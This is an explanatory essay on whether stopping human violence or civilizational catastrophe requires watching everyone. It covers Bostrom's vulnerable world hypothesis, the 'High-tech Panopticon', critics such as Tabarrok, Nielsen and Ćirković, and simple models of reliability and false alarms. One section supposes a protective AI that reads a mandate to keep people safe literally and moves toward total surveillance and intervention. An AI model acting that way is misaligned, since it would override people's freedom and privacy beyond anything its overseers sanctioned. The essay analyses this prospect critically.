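# Does Preventing Human Violence Require Watching Everyone?

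## What is the claim that preventing harm requires watching everyone?

Some philosophers and writers on technological risk hold that no authority, whether a state, a world government or an artificial intelligence (AI), could reliably stop people from harming one another without observing everyone all the time. Under such total observation, people or machines would monitor everyone's actions, including at home. This goes well beyond the cameras and phone records that police use today.

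The best-known statement of the claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about the destruction of civilization. The philosopher Michael Huemer, a defender of liberty, makes a similar argument in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) and finds it hard to answer. Neither endorses watching everyone outright. Bostrom offers no overall judgment, and Huemer ends by asking his readers for a better alternative. Ben Garfinkel's *The Future of Surveillance* (2018) describes the dilemma behind the debate, which is that too much surveillance can lead to creeping authoritarianism and too little can lead to catastrophe.

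An assault inside a home shows what the claim involves. Suppose a man decides on a Monday to attack the woman he lives with. He tells nobody, searches for nothing online and buys nothing. No one has ever called the police to the address. On Thursday evening he moves her phone to another room, locks the front door, takes a knife from a kitchen drawer and attacks her. The first blow comes about five minutes after he locks the door. What would a guardian, meaning any state or machine that undertook to stop him, have needed to know, and by when?

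Three questions that Bostrom asks about acts of mass destruction also apply to this smaller case: how long the act takes, how observable its steps are, and whether an observer can tell them from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. From Monday to Thursday the plan exists only in the man's head, and a camera in the living room would record nothing of it. Thursday's steps are visible only from inside the home, and they look ordinary, since people lock doors and take out knives every evening. Once his intention is unmistakable, the guardian has only seconds to act. To stop the assault rather than learn about it afterwards, it needs a sensor in the room, something that interprets the feed as it arrives, and a way to intervene in time, perhaps a voice from a loudspeaker or an officer already next door.

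### Prevention, deterrence and punishment

Most of what police and courts do about violence happens afterwards. Punishment needs only evidence that lasts, so a recording can be watched days later. Deterrence works earlier, when a person holds back because he believes he will be caught and doesn't want to be. Preventive policing stops a harmful act before it happens, whatever the person believes or fears, but only if the guardian knows about it in time.

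Cameras blur these differences because the same device can serve all three purposes. A writer in The American Conservative describes realizing that the surveillance of murderers was nothing special. The film of them became interesting only after the killing. Nobody had trained a camera on the killer that morning because they knew what he would do, since anyone who knew would presumably have stopped him.

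Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on catastrophic risks, imagined cameras everywhere and software that recognizes a crime in progress and alerts the police, in an essay for the magazine Aeon that Gizmodo excerpted. He argued that few people would commit an assault if they expected to be arrested within minutes, so the result would be "near-perfect deterrence". He still expected some violent crimes, those of "overwhelming passion or extreme irrationality". He also saw a slower benefit for people whose abusers have power over them. A child too frightened to report abuse could grow up, leave home and then report it with proof, though the abuser would be punished only years later.

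The remainder matters a great deal to the argument for total observation. In the kitchen case it may be most of the problem, if the man is past caring what happens to him. For mass destruction, Bostrom calls it the "apocalyptic residual", the small share of people who would cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that deterrence is inadequate against them even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught.

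### Bentham's panopticon

The usual image for total observation is the panopticon, a building designed for deterrence. Cells line the outer wall of a circular building, and an inspector sits in a central tower behind blinds. The inmates cannot see whether he is looking, so they behave as if he always were. The American Scholar's *Our Post-Privacy World* recounts that the engineer Samuel Bentham invented the panopticon while overseeing laborers on one of Prince Potemkin's Russian estates. His brother Jeremy, the philosopher, visited him in 1786 and developed the idea in a series of letters. In *Panopticon*, Jeremy recommended the design for prisons, factories, hospitals, schools and other establishments. The British government finally rejected the plan for a prison in 1813.

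In *Discipline and Punish*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault noted that the panopticon makes constant observation unnecessary. The tower could be empty, as long as the prisoner knows he could be watched at any time. But this works only on people who fear the consequences. Bostrom borrowed the name for his "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone and AI interprets the feed. His system has to actually watch people, because it has to stop those who aren't deterred by the prospect of capture.

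### Kinds of surveillance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to another person. Law and policy distinguish types of surveillance by what prompts them. Targeted surveillance monitors particular people or places because of a specific suspicion. Ben Emmerson (2014), in *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism*, his report as an independent expert for the United Nations, explains why the suspicion matters. Nearly all states require a judge or minister to authorize targeted surveillance beforehand, and that person can weigh the intrusion against its likely value to a particular investigation.

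Mass surveillance starts without suspicion. For instance, states tap fiber-optic cables and run search software over everybody's traffic. Its claimed advantage is that it reaches people the authorities have never noticed. The Council of Europe's *Mass Surveillance* (2018) similarly describes its aim as identifying a danger, whereas targeted methods investigate a known threat. Emmerson found the reasoning circular because it used the absence of suspicion to justify not requiring any. He wanted states to show concrete results.

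Total observation goes further than mass surveillance as states have practiced it, because it covers actions as well as communications, and private rooms as well as streets. Nobody suspected the man in the kitchen, so targeted surveillance would have missed him. He wrote no messages about his plan, so intercepting every email in the country would not have revealed it, and a street camera would have shown only a man coming home from work.

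### The argument in numbered steps

The argument has four premises and a conclusion. Huemer's essay is the closest published match, and Bostrom's article supplies much of the support.

1. The aim is to stop nearly every act of a given kind before it does its damage.
2. Anyone might be the offender.
3. Preparation for the act shows only to someone who is watching.
4. No other measure stops the act.

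Therefore the guardian must watch everyone.

A guardian that only had to halve the number of assaults would not need to watch everyone. It could concentrate on the households and streets with the worst records and ignore the rest. But Bostrom wants states to be able to prevent highly illegal acts "with extremely high reliability", even when they cannot deter the offender.

Anyone might be the offender, though not everyone is equally likely to be. Huemer says his prediction depends only on people being diverse, not on a dark view of human nature, because among 8 billion people somebody will think that destroying everything is a good idea. Bostrom similarly reasons that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting mass destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. A guardian could rank people by risk, but some offenders would come from the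 low end of the ranking, and a guardian that must stop nearly every act could not ignore low-risk people.

Some acts of violence, such as an attack in a kitchen, involve preparation that only someone watching the attacker could see. Building an atomic bomb is different because it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are difficult and expensive to make, so inspectors can monitor the material instead of the population. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment removes that option by imagining a bomb that needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

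The claim that nothing else works is the hardest to establish, since it covers measures that nobody has thought of yet. Huemer considers two alternatives to watching everyone. The first, tight control of the most dangerous technologies, has worked so far, but he doubts that anyone could anticipate every technology that would need it. The second, building defenses, has the same problem, and destroying things generally takes fewer resources than protecting them. Bostrom adds that censorship cannot stop people from independently rediscovering a dangerous idea, and that restrictions on materials fail when the ingredients are already everywhere.

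One of Huemer's readers suggested making manufacturers and sellers liable for what their customers do, so that they would vet buyers themselves. Another pointed to upbringing. Huemer replied that culture already teaches people not to murder, which makes murder rare, but not rare enough for a world in which each of 8 billion people could destroy everyone else.

Some other measures might also work but be worse than watching everyone. Armstrong's *Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option* lists other ways to eradicate street crime: drug treatments or lobotomies that remove criminal urges, preemptive measures against people the authorities identify early as potential criminals, and large-scale social manipulation. If any of these would work, premise 4 is false as stated. Its defender would have to say that no other *acceptable* measure stops the act, which turns a claim about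 what works into a moral comparison.

The conclusion is that watching everyone is necessary to prevent harm. It doesn't settle whether watching everyone would be enough, since the guardian must also arrive in time, or whether the aim is worth what it would require. Huemer notes that the monitoring would apply "especially" to government officials, so "everyone" includes the guardian's own staff.

### Three strengths of the aim

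Premise 1 concerns acts "of a given kind", and writers differ widely on which kind they mean. The most limited aim is to prevent destruction on the scale of civilization. Bostrom counts an event as civilizational devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. A broader aim is to prevent serious violence, such as murder, rape and assault in the home. The broadest is to prevent all harm, including theft, bribery, bullying and anything else the guardian counts as harm. Armstrong's essay covers the whole range, from illegal unpaid overtime to artificial pandemics, though he says the smaller benefits matter far less than preventing global catastrophe.

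An argument for one of these aims does not carry over to the others. Whether a guardian must stop nearly every act, for example, depends on how much harm each act can do. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is at least 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If each of them could destroy a city, a guardian that stopped 99 percent of them would still lose at least 80 cities. A guardian that stopped 99 percent of murders would have outdone every government in history, and few people would call it a failure for missing the rest.

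Huemer draws the same line by weighing the harms of surveillance against its benefits. He writes that the Soviet-bloc states suppressed crime effectively by spying on everyone, but that the poverty and oppression of those societies vastly outweighed the gain. (One of his readers distrusted the official crime figures, and another recalled a great deal of bribery and pilfering.) His view changes only for a future in which a single person can cheaply destroy everything. By his own account, then, the argument does not support watching everyone to prevent burglary or murder.

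People also agree less about what to forbid as the aim broadens. Bostrom limits his case to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and his definition mentions more than 99 percent of the population. Destroying a city meets that standard, but "all harm" does not, because people disagree about whether it includes drug use, insults or reckless sports. Armstrong addressed this difficulty in a follow-up on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He argued that a society able to catch every crime would have to make fewer acts illegal, and proposed starting by repealing the war on drugs.

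Evidence about small harms also doesn't transfer to large ones. The kitchen assault is a strong example of preparation that nobody outside can see, but it doesn't show that preparing a pathogen or a bomb is equally invisible, since the makers may need equipment, suppliers and months of work. The argument is sound only if all four premises hold for the same aim, and an advocate can easily combine the stakes of the largest harms with the invisibility of the smallest. Institutions can do something similar. Emmerson warned of measures that states justify by terrorism and then make available for much less serious purposes.

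### Why the question matters for AI

Police forces have never had to face the conclusion in full, because they could not have acted on it. Watching one person around the clock would take three people working eight-hour shifts. Software removes that limit. In 2014, Emmerson described states that already ran automated searches over the communications of an effectively unlimited number of users.

Suppose someone builds a protective AI, a system with the mandate and the power to stop humans from harming one another, and instructs it to keep people safe from each other. The instruction sets no acceptable number of failures, so read literally, it requires preventing nearly every harmful act. It also rules nobody out as a possible offender. The system can respond only to what its sensors or records capture. If it can only watch and intervene, it cannot use schools, courts, shelters or arms treaties.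 Then "no other measure stops the act" may be true of the measures available to the system, even where it is false of society as a whole.

In the online discussion of *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* (Leong, 2020), a post about Huemer's essay, one commenter expected transhumanists to propose a superintelligent AI as the missing alternative to monitoring everyone. The commenter objected that this was basically the monitoring option "with more tech". The strength of that objection depends largely on what the AI's designers want to prevent. "Keep people safe from each other" could equally mean preventing an engineered pandemic or preventing every shove at home.

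## How does the vulnerable world hypothesis arrive at universal surveillance?

Bostrom starts from the most limited aim, preventing the devastation of civilization, and argues that even this could require watching everybody on Earth. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for the effective altruism movement, traces an early version of this worry to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell was thinking of nuclear war, and Bostrom extended the worry to technologies that haven't been invented yet.

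### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful and cannot un-invent a technology.

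Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons shows what worse luck might have looked like. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also found that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make a bomb. He would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade his colleagues not to publish he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea further. Suppose he then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories. Students forced out of the field would try to work out the secret, and some would succeed. Physicists abroad would discover it for themselves.

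After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might confiscate batteries and ban glass production, although broken panes would still lie all over the country. To enforce the ban, it would pay informants, raid homes and monitor communications continuously. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

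Surveillance enters this story late, to enforce a ban on materials that everyone already owns. The rest of the paper generalizes from that point.

### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually acquire capabilities that will almost certainly devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition".

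That condition is the current world order, which he describes as having three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it "virtually impossible" for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. States also have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual. The anarchy is a matter of degree. Well-run states prevent most murders but not all, and Bostrom worries about what would happen if each remaining murderer could destroy far more.

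Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of humanity or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is well short of extinction. That death toll would be more than double the combined share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less. He set the threshold this high so that even someone highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it to avoid such a loss.

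The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability can close again, for instance when a defense becomes affordable, and the "unless" clause in the hypothesis allows for escape by changing the world order. The argument for surveillance concerns this second possibility.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Illustration |
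|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual cause it | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first survives relatively unharmed |
| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C |
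| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people who mean no harm set it off | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much each use destroys. A hydrogen bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon would clearly qualify. A bulky bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make might not, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could make a germ in that year that kills billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough. In the easy-nukes case, hundreds of people would have to act, but they could do so independently, without knowing of one another.

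Surveillance is central to Type-1 vulnerabilities because the danger comes from private individuals who act alone and aren't deterred by punishment. It matters much less for problems like global warming, where emissions take years to accumulate, so a government can penalize polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who aren't caught. Bostrom allows an exception for some fast-spreading social harms, such as a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it. Surveillance would also do little in the strangelet scenario, since the physicists would be running a legal experiment in good faith.

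Closer surveillance might even do harm in the first-strike case, because the dangerous parties are the states themselves. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better monitoring could make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic policing would make such conflict worse if there were no reliable way to settle international disputes.

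Bostrom wants strong global governance as well as preventive policing, and the two together make the surveillance universal. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its people would put every other country at risk. He compares such a country, which might simply have a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Some authority would have to be able to force it to take part. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, that authority could be a dominant superpower that imposed the scheme on everyone else.

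### Why the other remedies fall short

Bostrom considers several ways to avoid this, and he agrees that each would work against some black balls. But he wants a general capacity that would also work against black balls nobody has foreseen.

Giving up technology altogether would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. Giving up particular lines of research is more sensible. He would discourage work on laser isotope separation, for example, because a cheaper way to enrich uranium removes an obstacle to building bombs. Researchers could also try to develop defenses before the weapons they defend against, which he calls differential technological development. This gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction has a permanent advantage over defense.

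Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only something like 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need in order to devastate civilization, so he treats each tenfold step in that number as about equally likely. His estimate that one person in a million belongs to the residual implies about 8,000 people. If the number needed could lie anywhere from one to 8,000, the range covers 3.9 tenfold steps. Cutting the residual to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which is 0.3 of a step. The risk therefore falls by 0.3 divided by 3.9, or about 8 percent.

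Screening people's motives works better while a technology is still difficult to use. If only staff in a certain kind of laboratory could make a dangerous pathogen, vetting job applicants could reduce the risk for a few years, until the method got easier. In the global-warming case, ordinary motives are enough to cause harm. Bostrom guesses that a harmful act that saved people less than 1 percent of their income might tempt half the world's population.

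Secrecy still faces Szilard's problem, along with newer ones. If one journal rejects a paper, the scientist can send it to a laxer journal or post it online. Bostrom notes that when virologists argued over whether to publish certain bird flu results, the argument drew more attention to the results than publication would have. Controlling materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. More careful risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it, and one laboratory's caution achieves little if a careless laboratory later does the same work.

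That leaves surveillance combined with interception. But ruling out the alternatives depends heavily on requiring a general solution. A government that wanted protection only from engineered pathogens could license a handful of DNA suppliers and check the backgrounds of laboratory staff. Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to start with such measures, but he objects that they cover only some scenarios and may stop working. So the case for watching everyone depends on the need to prepare for dangers that nobody can yet specify.

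### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what intensive surveillance might look like in a short vignette, whose details he says are only for illustration. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, which has cameras and microphones facing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak through the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrest or some other penalty follows in the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings.

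In the vignette, people may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and vehicles. The man in the kitchen would be in view whether or not he wore it. Encrypting messages would not protect anyone either, since the authorities could see what people typed and what was on their screens.

The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can remove faces and name tags from the video until an investigation needs them. Both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the system could send an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens and forward it to the authorities only if at least 10 of them thought it deserved a closer look. In another footnote, he sketches a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.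 He deliberately gave the tags an Orwellian name as a reminder of the range of ways a government could use such a system.

The cost estimate is conditional, though other writers tend to repeat it as an actual price. If monitoring one person for a year came to cost around $140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that the system might soon be feasible and affordable.

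Surveillance has since developed in the direction he expected. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor of sustaining surveillance at scale, and Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, reports that the technology for industrial-scale observation is already in widespread use. Ball's opening example, however, is of federal agencies that buy bulk data and use it to link an anonymous social media account to a real name. Matching records this way is much easier for software than interpreting, in real time, what 8 billion people are doing with their hands.

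### Building the system in advance

Bostrom doubts that a government could wait until a black ball appeared and still build such a system in time. If a journal published a paper from a leading biology laboratory, and a week later a blogger explained how anyone could use the result to kill on a massive scale, the authorities might have days or hours to respond. The surveillance system would take many years to build, besides the time needed to win political support.

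International agreement could take even longer. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew they might be annihilated, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger and saved more than $10 trillion. But decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom therefore considers building the cameras and software for total observation in advance and leaving them largely unused until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it brings some of the harm of surveillance even while the system is idle. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that operate only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the law for many years, Sanchez wrote, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and would eventually tempt someone who panicked or meant harm.

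Bostrom answers the concern about tyranny in two ways. First, the designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and could show each official only the information that the purpose requires, an approach known as structured transparency. Second, a standby system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by forestalling a reckless one built in a crisis. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This second argument is possible, but it is speculation about how governments behave, and he concedes that a well-intentioned project could go wrong or inspire copies without its safeguards.

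A standby system also has a weakness he doesn't discuss. It helps only if the authorities recognize the danger and switch it on before the first attacker acts. In the blogger example, a reader may try the recipe before officials notice the post and agree on what it means. Preventing that would take some surveillance at all times, and the more there is, the closer the system comes to being always on.

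### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he takes them to be well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

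Bostrom's argument for surveillance relies only on the need to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns, and a reduction in ordinary crime is a side benefit. He says that at $140 a person the system would probably save money overall by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons, but his argument doesn't depend on those savings.

In April 2019 Bostrom presented the idea at TED in Vancouver. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, reported the talk as a case for mass government surveillance, but it also quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He told the newspaper that a general ability to withstand a black ball would require such surveillance, along with better ways of solving global coordination problems. On stage he conceded that both had "huge downsides".

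In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay defending political liberty and rapid technological progress, Tabarrok takes Bostrom to imply that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires continuous surveillance of everyone. A commenter on the essay replied that Bostrom calls such surveillance necessary only given a particular biological black ball. The commenter is right about the passage in dispute, but the summary at the front of Bostrom's paper makes a broader claim. It says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention exists.

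### Is there a black ball?

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to a draft of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. Tabarrok estimates from the record of past inventions that at most about one in 500 million balls is black, but he accepts that statistics can't settle the matter until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn.

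Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to distrust a record of past safety. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fires don't occur there, because carbon dioxide smothers them. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the inhabitants would have had a perfect safety record until they understood the chemistry, and they could have learned nothing about the danger from it.

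The example shows that an unsuspected black ball is possible, but not that one is likely. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Even a cheap device that wiped out humanity would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise, and complains that many people in technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. But if the strength of Bostrom's reason for surveillance depends on a probability that nobody can estimate, it is hard to say how much surveillance it could justify.

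### Who would use it?

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) questions how dangerous the apocalyptic residual is. Some people would commit mass killing to achieve a political goal, and a government might negotiate with them. Others want the destruction for its own sake, and they are probably fewer, less well connected and less competent. Terrible things already seem fairly easy to do, yet they keep not happening. Brewer infers that catastrophes are harder to cause than they look, that the people who want them are less capable than feared, or that current prevention efforts work better than people think.

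This is a good reason to doubt that a Type-1 vulnerability is close. It is less relevant to what would happen if one emerged, since by definition the technology would be easy enough for incompetent people to use. Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. These organized groups had the motive but lacked an easy method.

### Antidotes and maps

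Tabarrok's main proposal is to invent faster. Dangerous technologies can have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines against engineered germs, and society is safe if the antidote comes first or at the same time. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, one of them black and another its antidote. If society draws one ball at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote in half of all cases. If it draws ten at a time, there is a one in eleven chance that the two come out together, so the black ball comes first in about 45 percent of cases. If society can survive for a while after drawing the black ball, faster progress also shortens the wait for the antidote.

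The model assumes that every black ball has an antidote, and Tabarrok assumes that a world with all possible technologies would be safe. Bostrom allows that destruction might still have the advantage in such a world. Neither has evidence about technologies that don't exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, adds that defenses would have to be effective in all relevant domains, which is hard when many people have access to powerful AI. It asks under what conditions surveillance could fill the gap.

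The astronomer Milan Ćirković challenges the urn more directly in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, published in the same journal as Bostrom's paper. He objects that the urn makes invention look random. Engineers build on existing technologies step by step, he argues, so it should be possible to map which ones lead to which, as strategy games do with their "tech trees". Researchers could then locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. He grants that the map would be extremely complex, but argues that people have often called a technical task impossible shortly before somebody did it.

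Misuse may be a bigger problem than complexity. A reliable map of the easiest ways to destroy civilization would be just what the apocalyptic residual needs. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can raise risk by producing dangerous information, and Nielsen compares such knowledge to the demons in folk stories that appear when someone says their true name. The map would have to be kept strictly secret, and Bostrom argues that secrecy is at best a stopgap.

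### Would the watchers make the world safer?

Tabarrok also denies that a world state with these powers would reduce the danger. Bostrom's remedy would enable the state to prevent catastrophes, but governments often worsen problems they could solve, as when they subsidize fossil fuels. A world state would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep control, and might look for new black balls itself. Bostrom accepts part of this. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", and he told UnHerd that existential risk includes permanent lock-in as well as extinction. He doesn't compare that risk with the one surveillance would remove, so the paper can't show that trading one for the other is worthwhile.

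Ćirković suspects that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, because creeping totalitarianism would radicalize more people, which would seem to call for still more surveillance. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. His main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many people oppression turns toward mass destruction. The effect might also be modest by Bostrom's arithmetic. If surveillance doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000, it would add about 8 percent to the Type-1 risk, the same amount that halving the residual would remove.

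Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary. Nielsen also takes the hypothesis seriously, but suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether anyone could design surveillance with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are today.

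## How complete would the watching have to be?

Nielsen asks for a strong guarantee that surveillance would detect catastrophic threats. Bostrom wants extremely high reliability but gives no figure. The following model, which is not Bostrom's, is deliberately simple and starts with attackers who each make one attempt and act independently.

### The reliability a guardian would need

Let N be the number of people in the world, r the share of them who would attempt mass destruction if they could, and m the share of attempts that the guardian fails to stop. The expected number of successful attacks is N × r × m, and the chance that none succeeds is very close to e^(−N × r × m), where e is about 2.718.

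With 8 billion people and Bostrom's estimate of one in a million, there would be 8,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 80 | effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

Suppose a single success would be fatal, as with a germ that kills billions after one release. For a 90 percent chance of no successes, the guardian must keep the expected number to about 0.105, which means stopping about 99.9987 percent of attempts, or missing only one in 76,000. If civilization could survive ten successes, as it might if each destroyed one city, stopping 99.875 percent would be enough on average. But with ten successes expected, there is still about a one in 20 chance of 16 or more.

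Attacks that begin where no sensor reaches, that the software misreads, or that the police reach too late all count against the same allowance of 0.105 expected successes. If one person per million is dangerous, leaving a single town of about 105,000 people unwatched would use up that whole allowance, even if the guardian were perfect everywhere else and no attacker moved there on purpose. This is the best support for the word "everyone" in the argument, and it explains why Bostrom won't let any country opt out.

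The result depends heavily on r, which is a guess. If only one person in a billion were dangerous, there would be eight attempts, and stopping 98.7 percent of them would give the same 90 percent chance of no success. The share r should also include only people who could make the weapon work. If nine in ten could not, as Brewer's doubts about their competence suggest, the 8,000 attempts become 800.

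Ordinary assault has no such threshold. The harm adds up roughly one assault at a time, so a guardian that stops half of all assaults roughly halves the harm. The guardian can add cameras or patrols until the next one would prevent too little violence to justify its cost. The demand to watch everyone therefore comes from refusing to tolerate any failure, which preventing violence doesn't generally require.

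### What partial watching is worth

Bostrom assumes that the number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilization is about equally likely to fall within each tenfold range, an assumption statisticians call a log-uniform prior. The same assumption can also help estimate the value of surveillance that misses some attempts.

Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning W factors of ten, and the actual number of attackers is also within that range. Halving the number of attackers then lowers the probability of devastation by 0.30/W, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30. The reduction is 5 percentage points if the range spans six factors of ten and 10 points if it spans three, which matches Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 percent.

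A surveillance system that missed half of all attempts would have the same effect as halving the residual, reducing the risk by only 5 to 10 points. A system that missed 1 percent would cut successes a hundredfold, or two tenfold steps, and reduce the risk by 33 to 67 points. Under this prior, partial surveillance would reduce the risk substantially if it were accurate, but it would be far from a guarantee.

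In a rough illustration, Bostrom suggests that a new technology might be about equally likely to let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. He sets the threshold for devastation at 15 percent of humanity, or 1.2 billion deaths. Attackers would have to succeed 1,200 times to reach it in the mildest case, and 120, 12, two and one times in the others. Halving the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent none of these five disasters, so a 5 or 10 percent reduction in risk may even be too high an estimate. A system that missed 1 percent of the 8,000 would let about 80 through and prevent the two mildest disasters. The equal odds express ignorance and rest on no data, but they show how much depends on how many people each attacker could kill.

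### False alarms

The guardian also has to tell attackers apart from everyone else. The base rate is the share of the population that is dangerous, here one in a million. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people that the system flags.

Suppose the system flags 99 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of harmless people. It would flag 7,920 of the 8,000 attackers and about 8 million harmless people, roughly 1,000 for each attacker. A flag would raise the probability that someone is an attacker from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

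A thousand innocent people per plotter is ten times the number Bostrom thought a frightened public would agree to jail. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which is almost the same standard. Meeting it would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent, which would still flag about 790,000 harmless people. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests only barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment and materials. That would be easier to justify for so many people, but it would not prevent a bomb made of glass and a battery.

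People may tolerate false alarms better when the consequences are mild. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) applied *contextual integrity*, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows suit their setting, to air travel. Its experiment found that false alarms were surprisingly acceptable, but extra questions at an airport are much less serious than prison.

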